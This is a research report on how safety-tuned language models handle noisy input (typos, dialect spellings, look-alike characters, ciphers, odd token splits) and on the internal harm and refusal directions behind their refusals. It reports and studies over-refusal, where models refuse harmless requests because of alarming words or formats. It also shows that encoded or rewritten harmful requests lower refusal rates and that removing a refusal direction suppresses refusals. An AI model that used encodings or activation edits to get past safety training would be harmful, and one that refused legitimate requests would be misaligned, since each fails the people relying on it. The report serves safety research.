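# Text normalisation and intent recognition under noisy input in safety-tuned language models

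## Noisy input, canonical text and refusal

Text normalisation means rewriting irregular text to bring it closer to its ordinary written form before a program processes it. Intent recognition means identifying what a message asks for and whether that is harmful, however it is written. Both matter for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, because users mistype, spell as they speak, paste in odd characters from other software, and occasionally write in code. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but it is not obvious that this training still works when the spelling is wrong.

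In this report, canonical text is the ordinary written form of a message, with standard spelling and characters. Noisy input departs from that form, by accident or on purpose, but its meaning can still be recovered. Recovery means reconstructing the canonical text or its meaning, either inside the model or by a separate program.

### From a misspelled question to an answer

When someone types "Which doctro treats an earache?", a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the string into tokens, which are fixed pieces, often parts of words, from a list called the vocabulary. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that each token has an integer ID, which selects a vector from the model's embedding table. The network receives these vectors in order, rather than the letters themselves.

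Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. A given string therefore always yields the same sequence, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, call its canonical tokenization. Common words such as "doctor" usually end up as one token, while rare strings such as "doctro" stay in pieces, perhaps "doct" and "ro", though the cut differs between tokenizers. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, point out that vocabularies rarely contain corrupted words, so swapping two letters can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones.

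Inside the model, detokenization combines the fragments into a representation of the whole word. If that succeeds, the later layers can process the question much as if it were spelled correctly. The model then generates its output token by token, and at some point in this process its computation determines whether it answers or refuses. The question is harmless, so the model should answer it with information about ear specialists.

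A normaliser placed before the tokenizer could turn "doctro" into "doctor", so that the model receives the common token. A guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe, could check the question before the model receives it or the answer after the model produces it. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) evaluated both input and output safeguards in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, including Llama Guard, which classifies prompts as well as responses. A guard model placed before the normaliser has to handle "doctro" itself, while one placed after it receives only the corrected text, including any wrong correction.

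### Five kinds of noise

"Noise" covers changes at different points on this path. Some types change the characters and therefore the tokens, while one changes only the tokens.

| Kind of noise | Harmless example | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "doctor" becomes "doctro" | Change | Change |
| Dialect or texting spelling | "doing" becomes "doin" | Change | Change |
| Look-alike or invisible character | "cat" with a Cyrillic letter for the Latin "a" | Change, though the word looks the same | Change, unless the tokenizer first restores the plain character |
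| Encoding | "The sun" becomes "Wkh vxq" | Change throughout | Change throughout |
| Changed token split | "cat" as "c" and "at" | Stay the same | Change |

Research on spelling correction usually describes typing errors as insertions, deletions, substitutions or transpositions of characters. "Doctro" for "doctor" is a transposition. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) adds mistakes that come from input methods, the software people use to type Japanese or Chinese. With an input method, a slip can produce a valid but wrong character.

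A typing error does not always split a word into more tokens. "Teh" is so common on the web that a tokenizer built from web text may hold it as a single token. A model can still go wrong when the error is a single token. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models they tested answered incorrectly, although both words exist as whole tokens.

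Those fourteen models each have about one billion parameters and share their architecture, data sources and starting values, but they use different tokenizers. The questions are simple, such as asking for the capital of France. Robustness is measured by the relative drop in accuracy, (*A* − *B*) / *A*, where *A* is accuracy on canonical text and *B* is accuracy on the noisy version. The average drop was 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other four languages for a category that pools typing errors, spacing faults, scanning errors and look-alike characters. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), larger models kept more of their accuracy as the number of mistyped tokens rose to sixteen, but they still lost some.

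Unlike typing errors, dialect and texting spelling are usually intentional. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, give the examples "u" for "you" and "doin" for "doing". A tokenizer may hold "doing" as one token and split "doin" into "do" and "in". If it always separates digits from letters, a form like "2day" can never become a single token. Dialect can also change the grammar without changing any spelling. The paper's test sentences include "How do I hire an ethical hacker?", a dialect version, "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", and a version with the typo "ehtical". All three ask for the same legitimate service, but a crude filter might react to the word "hacker". The typo also misspells "ethical", the word that makes the request look innocent.

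A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but comes from a different script or range of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Homoglyphs and invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, can both enter a message by accident when someone copies text between systems. On average, the *TokSuite* models lost 11% of their accuracy with English homoglyphs and 53% with styled Unicode text, such as letters in circles. The drop for styled text was the largest of any category, even though people read it with little effort. These are small models without safety tuning, so the figures measure reading and have no direct bearing on refusal.

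An encoding, such as base64, Morse code or a substitution cipher, is a rule that rewrites every character of a text. Maskey and colleagues use the sentence "The sun rises in the east.", which becomes "Wkh vxq ulvhv lq wkh hdvw." when each letter is shifted three places along the alphabet. Almost none of the original tokens survive, and the model has to reverse the rule before it can respond to the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1 that averages three measures of correct decoding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 on this cipher and 0.98 on Morse code, but only 0.12 on the Vigenère cipher, in which the shift varies from letter to letter. Mistral Large scored 0.07 on the simple shift, which shows that models of the same generation can differ widely. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show what current systems can decode.

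The remaining kind of noise changes how a string is split into tokens but leaves the string itself unchanged. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the valid tokenizations of a string *x* as every token sequence *t* for which decode(*t*) = *x*. One of these is the canonical tokenization, and all the others are non-canonical. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) also distinguishes typing errors, which alter the visible text, from changes in segmentation alone.

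Someone typing into an ordinary chat window cannot choose how a word is split into tokens. The split changes when a program passes token IDs directly to the model, or when developers alter the tokenizer after training. The effect depends heavily on where the word is split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split "advanced" in two ways in Llama 2-7B. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet".

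In English, random splits do only modest damage on average to the better models. Across 20 benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance under random splits, while OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. They also found evidence that models process odd splits as if the text contained misspellings, which is a good reason to treat this case with the others. English is a favourable case, though. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi found that random splits reduced average performance by 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

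### Safety tuning and refusal

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Safety tuning then teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. For example, the published recipe for the Tülu 3 model family trains first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested the model after each stage on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in ordinary text. The refusal rate for harmful requests was 1.00 after the first stage and 0.96 after the last, while the rate for harmless requests fell from 0.45 to 0.16. The recipe includes harmless examples chosen to contrast with harmful ones, and most of the improvement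 after the first stage was in learning when to answer.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) counts a response as a refusal when the assistant declines, avoids the question or says that it cannot answer. For factual questions, it also counts "I don't know". This broad definition is a problem for noisy input because it may count both "I can't make out this message" and "I can't help with that" as refusals, although only the second need involve a judgment of harm.

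Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. It can result from surface filtering, in which a model reacts to words, characters or format without identifying what the person is asking. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests for this with harmless prompts in which "shoot" refers to a competitive game or "liquidate assets" to venture capital. Noisy input adds disputed cases of over-refusal. Maskey and colleagues asked models only to decode passages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of exact decoding was 0.71 on harmless texts and 0.46 on harmful instructions. They count this gap as over-refusal, arguing that restoring a sentence is not the same as acting on it. However, the harmless and harmful texts also differed in length and style, so part of the gap may be unrelated to refusal.

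### Why a model's behaviour might change under noise

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the best-known explanation, the hypothesis of mismatched generalisation, in *Jailbroken*, a study of models of that period, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Pretraining covers an enormous range of writing, including ciphers and odd spellings, but safety tuning covers far less of it, so a model may understand a form of input to which its safety training does not extend. They concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and argued that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem.

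Under this hypothesis, the model works out what a harmful request in an unfamiliar form is asking but still fails to refuse it. If this is right, a model will refuse fewer harmful requests in that form than in standard text, but will still answer harmless ones.

But the model may be unable to read the input at all. Its response, whether confusion, a wrong guess or a refusal, then reflects no judgment about the request. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B decoded none of the text they wrote in a bold Unicode alphabet and refused every message in it, harmful or harmless.

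A model may also decode the input correctly but refuse because of its format. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in ordinary text. When the same requests were written in look-alike characters, which it could decode, it refused 99% of both. These requests came inside a template that labelled them as encoded. In a separate run, that template raised refusals of harmless requests to 83% with no characters altered, so the characters were not the main cause of the increase.

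These results do not refute the 2023 hypothesis. In the same experiments, Tülu-3-8B refused 95% of harmful requests in ordinary text but only 44% in a rewritten form that it decoded without error, and it refused only 6% of harmless requests. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, although an answer is not necessarily harmful just because the model didn't refuse. All four models in the study have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and which explanation fits depends on both the model and the rewriting.

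The explanations call for different repairs. If the model cannot read a message, correcting the spelling may be enough, but if it has learned to distrust a format, or to trust it too readily, the fault lies in its training. One question is therefore whether safe behaviour depends on recovering the intended text at all, or whether a model can refuse and answer correctly without doing so. Another is what normalisers and guard models change when they are placed in front of the model, since they can make mistakes of their own. Answering either question requires tests that can distinguish intent recognition from surface filtering. Counting refusals of harmful requests is not enough, because Mistral-7B scores perfectly on that measure with text it cannot read. The harm gap also takes account of harmless requests, since it is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on matched harmless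 prompts in the same written form.

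## How models rebuild words from misspelled or split text

Recovering the meaning of a noisy request can involve at least three different tasks. If the word "doctor" arrives as "doc" and "tor", the model only has to join the pieces. If it arrives as "doctro", joining the pieces gives a string that isn't a word, so the model has to work out which word the writer meant. If it arrives as "grfwru", with each letter moved three places along the alphabet, the model has to reverse the rule that produced it. Researchers understand the first task best, and their results for it do not always hold for the other two.

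### Joining the pieces of a correct word

A language model passes the vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Through attention, each position can only receive information from itself and earlier positions, so the representation of a whole word forms at its last fragment, the first position with access to all the fragments.

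To measure whether this detokenization succeeds, Busigin and Pinter took English words that a tokenizer holds as a single token and forced them into pieces. They then compared two vectors from the model's second-to-last layer: **s**, at the last fragment of the split word, and **w**, at the intact token. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two:

canonicity = (**s** · **w**) / (‖**s**‖ ‖**w**‖)

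A canonicity score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. In Llama 2-7B, splits with higher scores more often led to the same prediction as the intact word. The most likely next token was the same for 78% of splits in the highest-scoring fifth and 24% in the lowest.

When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's next-token probabilities were almost identical to those after the intact word, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.05, where zero means no difference. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model failed to recognise the word. Similarly, "shown" has a canonicity of 0.96 when split into "sh" and "own", but only 0.29 when split into "show" and "n", where the most likely continuation turns the "n" into "nights". A person would probably expect the reverse, since the second split of each word follows its grammar.

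Busigin and Pinter located the components responsible by activation patching. They ran the model on two inputs, copied one internal vector from the first run into the second, let the second run finish, and checked how far its result had moved towards the first. One set of inputs consisted of pairs that share their last fragment. For example, "po" and "or" succeeds in forming "poor", with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" and "or" fails to form "error", with 0.48. Since the last fragment is the same, any difference there must come from the first fragment, by way of attention. They copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how closely the final vector now resembled "poor":

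gap closed = (*c*_patched − *c*_before) / (*c*_source − *c*_before)

Here *c*_before and *c*_patched are the similarities to the source word before and after the patch, and *c*_source is the similarity in the successful run. On average, the patch at Layer 1 (the model's second layer, since numbering starts at zero) raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap to the 0.91 in successful runs. No single-component patch at any other layer had as large an effect. On a measure that suits both split words and ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for the phrases, so the effect is mostly specific to joining fragments.

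In a second set of pairs, the words share their first fragment instead. The model rebuilds "folder" well from "fo" and "lder", but rebuilds "food" badly from "fo" and "od". Here the attention patch closed 1% of the gap, and a patch to the feed-forward output at Layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal from the earlier fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines that signal with the fragment already in place. In words of three or more fragments, the middle fragments pass the signal along. Closing 80% of the gap required the layers up to Layer 2 for two-fragment words and up to Layer 6 for six-fragment words.

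With the patch, the model's top prediction also matched the one for the source word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. The match rate for successful splits was 60.4%, so one attention output accounts for a good part of the process but far from all of it.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, which come from eight families and have between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers needed to close 80% of the gap varied with how a model represents the order of tokens. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, took one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten.

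Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found support for the attention stage in GPT-2 without running the model. They broke the formula for first-layer attention scores into six terms, one of which compares only the embeddings of two tokens. In two of the attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel, this term for the fragment "iens" is largest when it is paired with "sap", as in "sapiens". The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. The trained weights therefore already steer attention towards fragments that are close and belong together. This preference only starts the process, though, because the two larger GPT-2 models among the twelve did not close 80% of the gap until Layer 7.

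Because the joining happens early, its success can be predicted before the model produces any text. Busigin and Pinter took early-layer vectors from the most and least successful fifths of splits, averaged each group, and scored new splits by their position along the line between the two averages. This probe's AUROC is the probability that a random successful split scores higher than a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 2-7B, it was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words inside Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. A working detector would have a harder task because it would also have to classify the middle three-fifths of splits, which the probe did not.

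Every word in these experiments exists as a single token, because measuring canonicity requires comparing a split word with its single-token version. The rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers split in practice have no such version, and neither does the misspelling "doctro". It is still unknown whether the same mechanism handles them.

### Retrieval or composition

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier described detokenization as retrieval from an inner lexicon, a store of words in the feed-forward layers that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. In one test, they used words that the tokenizer normally splits and inserted the internal vector from each word's last fragment into a prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, Llama 2-7B repeated 64% of these words correctly. No layer's vector worked for 22.6% of the words, which suggests that the lexicon has gaps.

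In another experiment, deleting the feed-forward updates that resembled the full word, which occur in about 5% of layers, cut the share of split words that the model rebuilt from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect. When country names were split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Random deletions reduced this to 74%, and deleting the updates that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. A model that fails to rebuild a word can therefore also fail to recall facts about what the word names.

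In both accounts, attention first gathers the earlier fragments, and the feed-forward layers play a central role. Kaplan and colleagues hold that these layers retrieve a stored word, while Busigin and Pinter argue that they compute the word afresh through a continuous transformation. When Busigin and Pinter multiplied the Layer 1 feed-forward output by a factor that rose from 0 to 1, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the sudden jump they would expect from a lookup.

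This test is weaker than it first appears because it scales the layer's output after the layer has computed it. A vector fetched from storage would probably also blend in gradually as the scaling factor increased. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft". They describe a word as a combination of several vectors that may be represented in more than one layer, which is already quite different from a dictionary with one entry per word.

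The two accounts also put the process at different depths. Patching closes most of the gap by layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, but Kaplan and colleagues could read the original word from the last fragment with high accuracy only from layer 8 onwards. These measurements are compatible because patching detects when later layers have enough information to finish the word, which can happen before the vector resembles the finished word closely enough for the other method to detect it.

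### Accuracy when correct text arrives in odd pieces

The benchmark results of Zheng and colleagues and of Ghosh and Jyothi show how well detokenization works in practice. The table compares their averages for random splits with those for a harsher test, in which the researchers split the text into single characters. All the models are instruction-tuned. The English questions cover science, common sense, trivia, mathematics and reading, while the multilingual study uses six tasks.

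| Study | Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B, tested in both studies, kept clearly less of its performance across languages than in English. The studies used different benchmarks and sampled splits differently, so the gap only roughly measures the disadvantage. Losses also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. OLMo-2-7B lost 37 percentage points on an easy science test but only 4 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

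Ghosh and Jyothi link the losses to fragmentation, the number of tokens a tokenizer normally produces per word. Languages with higher fragmentation were more sensitive to odd splits. Most of the loss remained when the researchers used only splits within 5% of the canonical length, so the position of the cuts matters in itself and longer input is not the main cause. Their main analysis leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters. The averages are therefore weak evidence about the languages that tokenizers handle worst.

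Larger models did somewhat better. On a question-answering task, the relative loss fell from 14.6% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 10.8% for the one with 14 billion. Extra training raised accuracy but did not make a model less sensitive to how the text was split. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, each tokenized in 30 ways, from the canonical split to single characters. Its accuracy across languages on random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, which they count as an effective remedy. But its accuracy on canonical text also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, and the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%.

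The two studies disagree about which tasks suffer most. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their performance when they wrote short answers than when they chose from a list. They suggest that a model's own output, which it produces in canonical tokens, gives it something familiar to build on. Ghosh and Jyothi found that short-answer tasks were more sensitive overall, so this explanation does not seem to apply generally.

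Models learn to answer oddly split text fluently during instruction tuning, when they are trained on example instructions and answers. Zheng and colleagues split instructions into single characters and gave them to the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which have had only pretraining. The output was full of forms such as "Yoou" and "haviin", and at most 32% of the words were on a list of the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining.

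The models could recognise the words even before tuning. When the researchers asked them to repeat an oddly split word, base Llama-3.1-8B was right 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. Both were close to chance, at 48.2% and 55.8%, at telling a genuine misspelling from a correct but oddly split word. The researchers take this as evidence that models mistake odd splits for misspellings. They argue that the base model then continues in the same faulty style, while the tuned model has learned to answer in clean text whatever the instruction looks like.

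A further experiment compared a small Llama model fine-tuned with and without the template that marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins. Without the template, the share of common words in the output fell from 79% to 7%. The model seems to learn to separate the user's text from its own reply, rather than to read better.

### Repairing a misspelling

Kaplan and colleagues compared joining split words with repairing misspelled ones in Llama 2-7B. They looked for the vocabulary token closest to the internal vector at a word's last fragment. At the best layer, this token was the original word in more than 80% of cases when they had artificially split a correctly spelled word, and in about 40% when they had swapped, deleted or inserted a letter. When a match at any layer counted as success, the rates were 93.2% and 66%. Repair is clearly harder than joining, although a low rate doesn't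 prove that the model missed the meaning, because later text or other positions may supply it.

The experiments in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* separate the two tasks inside the model. The models had to name a word from its definition, so that "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". The researchers inserted a random character into an important word, turning "young" into "youneg". That changes the spelling and also doubles the number of tokens, so they added a control in which the correct word arrives as "y" and "oung". They then scored each neuron, one of the many units inside a feed-forward layer, by its average activation *s* on each kind of input:

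Δ = *s*_typo − max(*s*_clean, *s*_split)

A high score means that the neuron responds to the misspelling, not just to the extra token. All the models had many such neurons in their middle layers, which use context from the wider sentence. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also had them in their late layers. Repairing a misspelling apparently uses more context than joining fragments does, as one would expect. When "weak" is written instead of "week", there are no fragments to join, and only the rest of the sentence reveals the mistake.

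These neurons appear to do general language processing rather than act as a built-in spelling corrector. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring 0.5% in the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy with one typo fell from 0.86 to 0.73, and accuracy on clean text fell further, from 1.00 to 0.84. The method also cannot distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error merely disturbs.

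*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests accuracy more broadly, using 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters and text in 12 languages. Its program, MulTypo, imitates human typing errors. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swaps letters typed with different hands, and puts more errors into longer words. It leaves numbers alone so that an error cannot change the calculation in a mathematics problem.

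With about one error per ten words, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models lost 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7% of their average score, in order of increasing size. Size helped less in the Qwen3 family, which lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. The task also made a large difference. Qwen's score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at about one error per ten words. Its accuracy on school mathematics, which takes several steps of reasoning, fell from around 40% to around 27% when the rate rose to seven errors per ten words. Deciding whether a request is harmful looks more like the sentence test than the mathematics, which gives some reason to expect it to survive ordinary typos, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

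The kind of error also affects accuracy. On mathematics problems with four errors for every ten words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 42.7% with MulTypo's errors and 26.0% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining text already contains many typical human mistakes. If so, experiments that insert random characters, like the one with "youneg", overstate how much ordinary typos harm performance.

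Misspellings, like odd splits, reduce performance more in languages other than English. At the lowest error rate, Gemma lost nothing in English but 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Russian is well represented in training data, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the gap. There is less evidence on input-method errors. MulTypo covers only physical keyboards with alphabetic scripts, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* names one comparable benchmark for Chinese, READIN, which includes mistakes made when typing words by their pronunciation.

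Zhao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on clean text, but in many cases lost as many points to typos, or more. On school mathematics, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at four errors for every ten words. These scores measure whether answers were right, so they are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that tuning made answers fluent while the recognition of oddly split words stayed about the same. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled input either.

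### Decoding a cipher

Little of this evidence applies to encoded text. The fragments of "grfwru" belong to no English word, so a model can't recover "doctor" by joining them or by looking for a similar spelling. Models also differ far more at decoding, judging by their scores on the three-place shift, than at joining fragments. Even the weakest model in the table above kept most of its performance under random splits. A high score on odd splits or typos therefore does not show whether a model can read a cipher.

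Zheng and colleagues found that splitting text into single characters improved Llama-3.1-8B's performance on tasks that depend on individual letters. Its accuracy at counting a letter rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, and its score for finding words to fit an acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4%. Ordinary tokens seem to make letters harder for a model to use. Because substitution ciphers replace individual letters, character-level input might help a model decode them, even though it lowers accuracy on most other tasks. Zheng and colleagues did not test it on ciphers.

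## How recognised harm becomes a refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model that has recovered the words must also recognise the harm, and this recognition must change what it writes. Researchers study these two steps by looking for directions in the model's activations (the vectors that each layer computes at each token position) that correspond to harm or to refusal.

### Finding and testing a direction

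The usual method starts with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Researchers run the model on both, record the activation at one layer and one token position, and average each set. The difference between the two averages gives the direction, which *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) scales to length 1:

**r** = (**m**_harmful − **m**_harmless) / ‖**m**_harmful − **m**_harmless‖

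Here **m**_harmful and **m**_harmless are the average activations over harmful and harmless prompts, with 450 of each in that study. The dot product of **r** with a new prompt's activation measures how far that activation points towards the harmful set. Used this way, the direction **r** is a simple probe, a classifier that takes activations as its input.

Any other difference between the two sets also affects their averages. In the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used, the harmless requests match the harmful ones by theme, but the harmful ones are longer, averaging 86 characters against 74. Length alone separates the two sets with an AUROC of 0.65.

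Researchers therefore also intervene on the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, give the two standard operations on an activation **x**:

adding: **x**′ = **x** + α**r**

removing: **x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **r**)**r**

Researchers call this addition steering, and α sets its strength. Removal subtracts the part of **x** that lies along **r**. If steering makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removal makes it refuse less, the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

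In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction strongly controlled whether the model refused, in each model they studied. They chose that direction by testing how intervening on it changed the model's behaviour, not by how well it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Many later papers treated it as the model's representation of harm, but a direction found by comparing harmful and harmless prompts could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because the harmful prompts are usually also the ones the model refuses.

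### Several directions with a similar effect

Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts that call for refusal or tend to provoke it. Some sets contained harmful requests, others contained requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, and one contained harmless requests that models often refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular, so a single direction doesn't describe every kind of refusal.

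Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Steering made the model refuse more without making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The results varied more in the other two models. In Qwen-7B, the direction from incomplete requests left both refusal rates near 50%.

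The replies did differ in wording. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while directions from safety prompts produced replies about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues trace the similar effects to a small core of internal features shared by all eleven kinds of refusal, alongside a larger number of features specific to one or a few kinds. Expressions of confusion and harm-based refusals therefore seem to share some of the same mechanisms, so a high reading on a general refusal direction does not show which one the model is about to give.

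### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a model represents harm separately from refusal. They studied Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models and Qwen2-7B, all with seven or eight billion parameters. These models receive each message in a chat template, which adds special tokens after the user's text to end the user's turn and start the assistant's. The researchers read activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template, just before the reply begins. Activations at both positions can depend on the whole instruction.

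Leaving out the closing template tokens, which an ordinary chat user cannot do, reduced refusal of harmful requests from 96–100% to 59–85%. These tokens evidently contribute to the refusal itself.

At each position, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored a new activation **h** in each layer by which average it resembled more:

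*s* = cos(**h**, **m**_refused harmful) − cos(**h**, **m**_answered harmless)

A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused. When the model responds correctly, the score does little to distinguish harm from refusal, because the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The score is more informative when the model makes a mistake, by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

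At the end of the instruction, the model represented harmful requests it had answered mostly like other harmful requests, and harmless requests it had refused mostly like other harmless ones. At the end of the template, its representations of these same requests grouped by whether it had answered or refused them. This change appeared in all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal emerged only in the later layers.

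The researchers then computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the best harm direction made the model refuse 94% of these requests and the best refusal direction 100%, but the harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

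Since both directions can cause refusals, that experiment cannot show that they represent different things. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judged a request harmful thus had to answer with an affirmative word, while "No", the answer for a harmless request, resembles a refusal. Steering harmless requests along the harm direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harm direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

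The strongest evidence in the study is that the two interventions have opposite effects on the same question. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the harm steering on newer models. The steering reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect also occurs in these models but is far from total. The paper also found that refusal depends on different information in different models. Of four models, two fitted the account in which refusal follows a harm signal, a third appeared to use broader moral content, and the fourth was unclear.

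#### Over-refusal

The separation also suggests how over-refusal can arise. Llama 3 refused "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?", from a test set of harmless requests with alarming words. If the model mistook this for a violent request, the request's harm score should be high. But in Llama 2, where the researchers compared the two scores directly, harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harm scores. The refusal therefore seems to come from something other than a judgment of harm, such as a reaction to words like "sever".

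Zhao, Huang and colleagues averaged the harm score over layers and classified a request as harmful if the average was above zero. This method correctly classified 100% of the harmless requests refused by Llama 2, 79% of those refused by Llama 3 and 92% of those refused by Qwen2.

The score did less well on harmful requests that the models had answered, flagging 94% of them in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. In those last two models, many of the requests that should have been refused produced no clear harm signal by this measure. The researchers acknowledge that zero may not be the best cut-off, so some of the misses may come from the classifier. Still, the figures don't support a general claim that models detect harm whenever they fail to refuse.

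The harm signal is also more specific to each category of harm than the refusal signal. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harm directions for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal was 0.89. Joad and colleagues found varied refusal directions, which is compatible with this result because many of their directions came from requests that were not harmful.

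### Where in the network this happens

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured the harm signal at each layer as the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and a harm direction learned for that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and reached 0.4 or more in the late ones. For harmless prompts, it averaged near zero throughout. Three other model families showed the same pattern.

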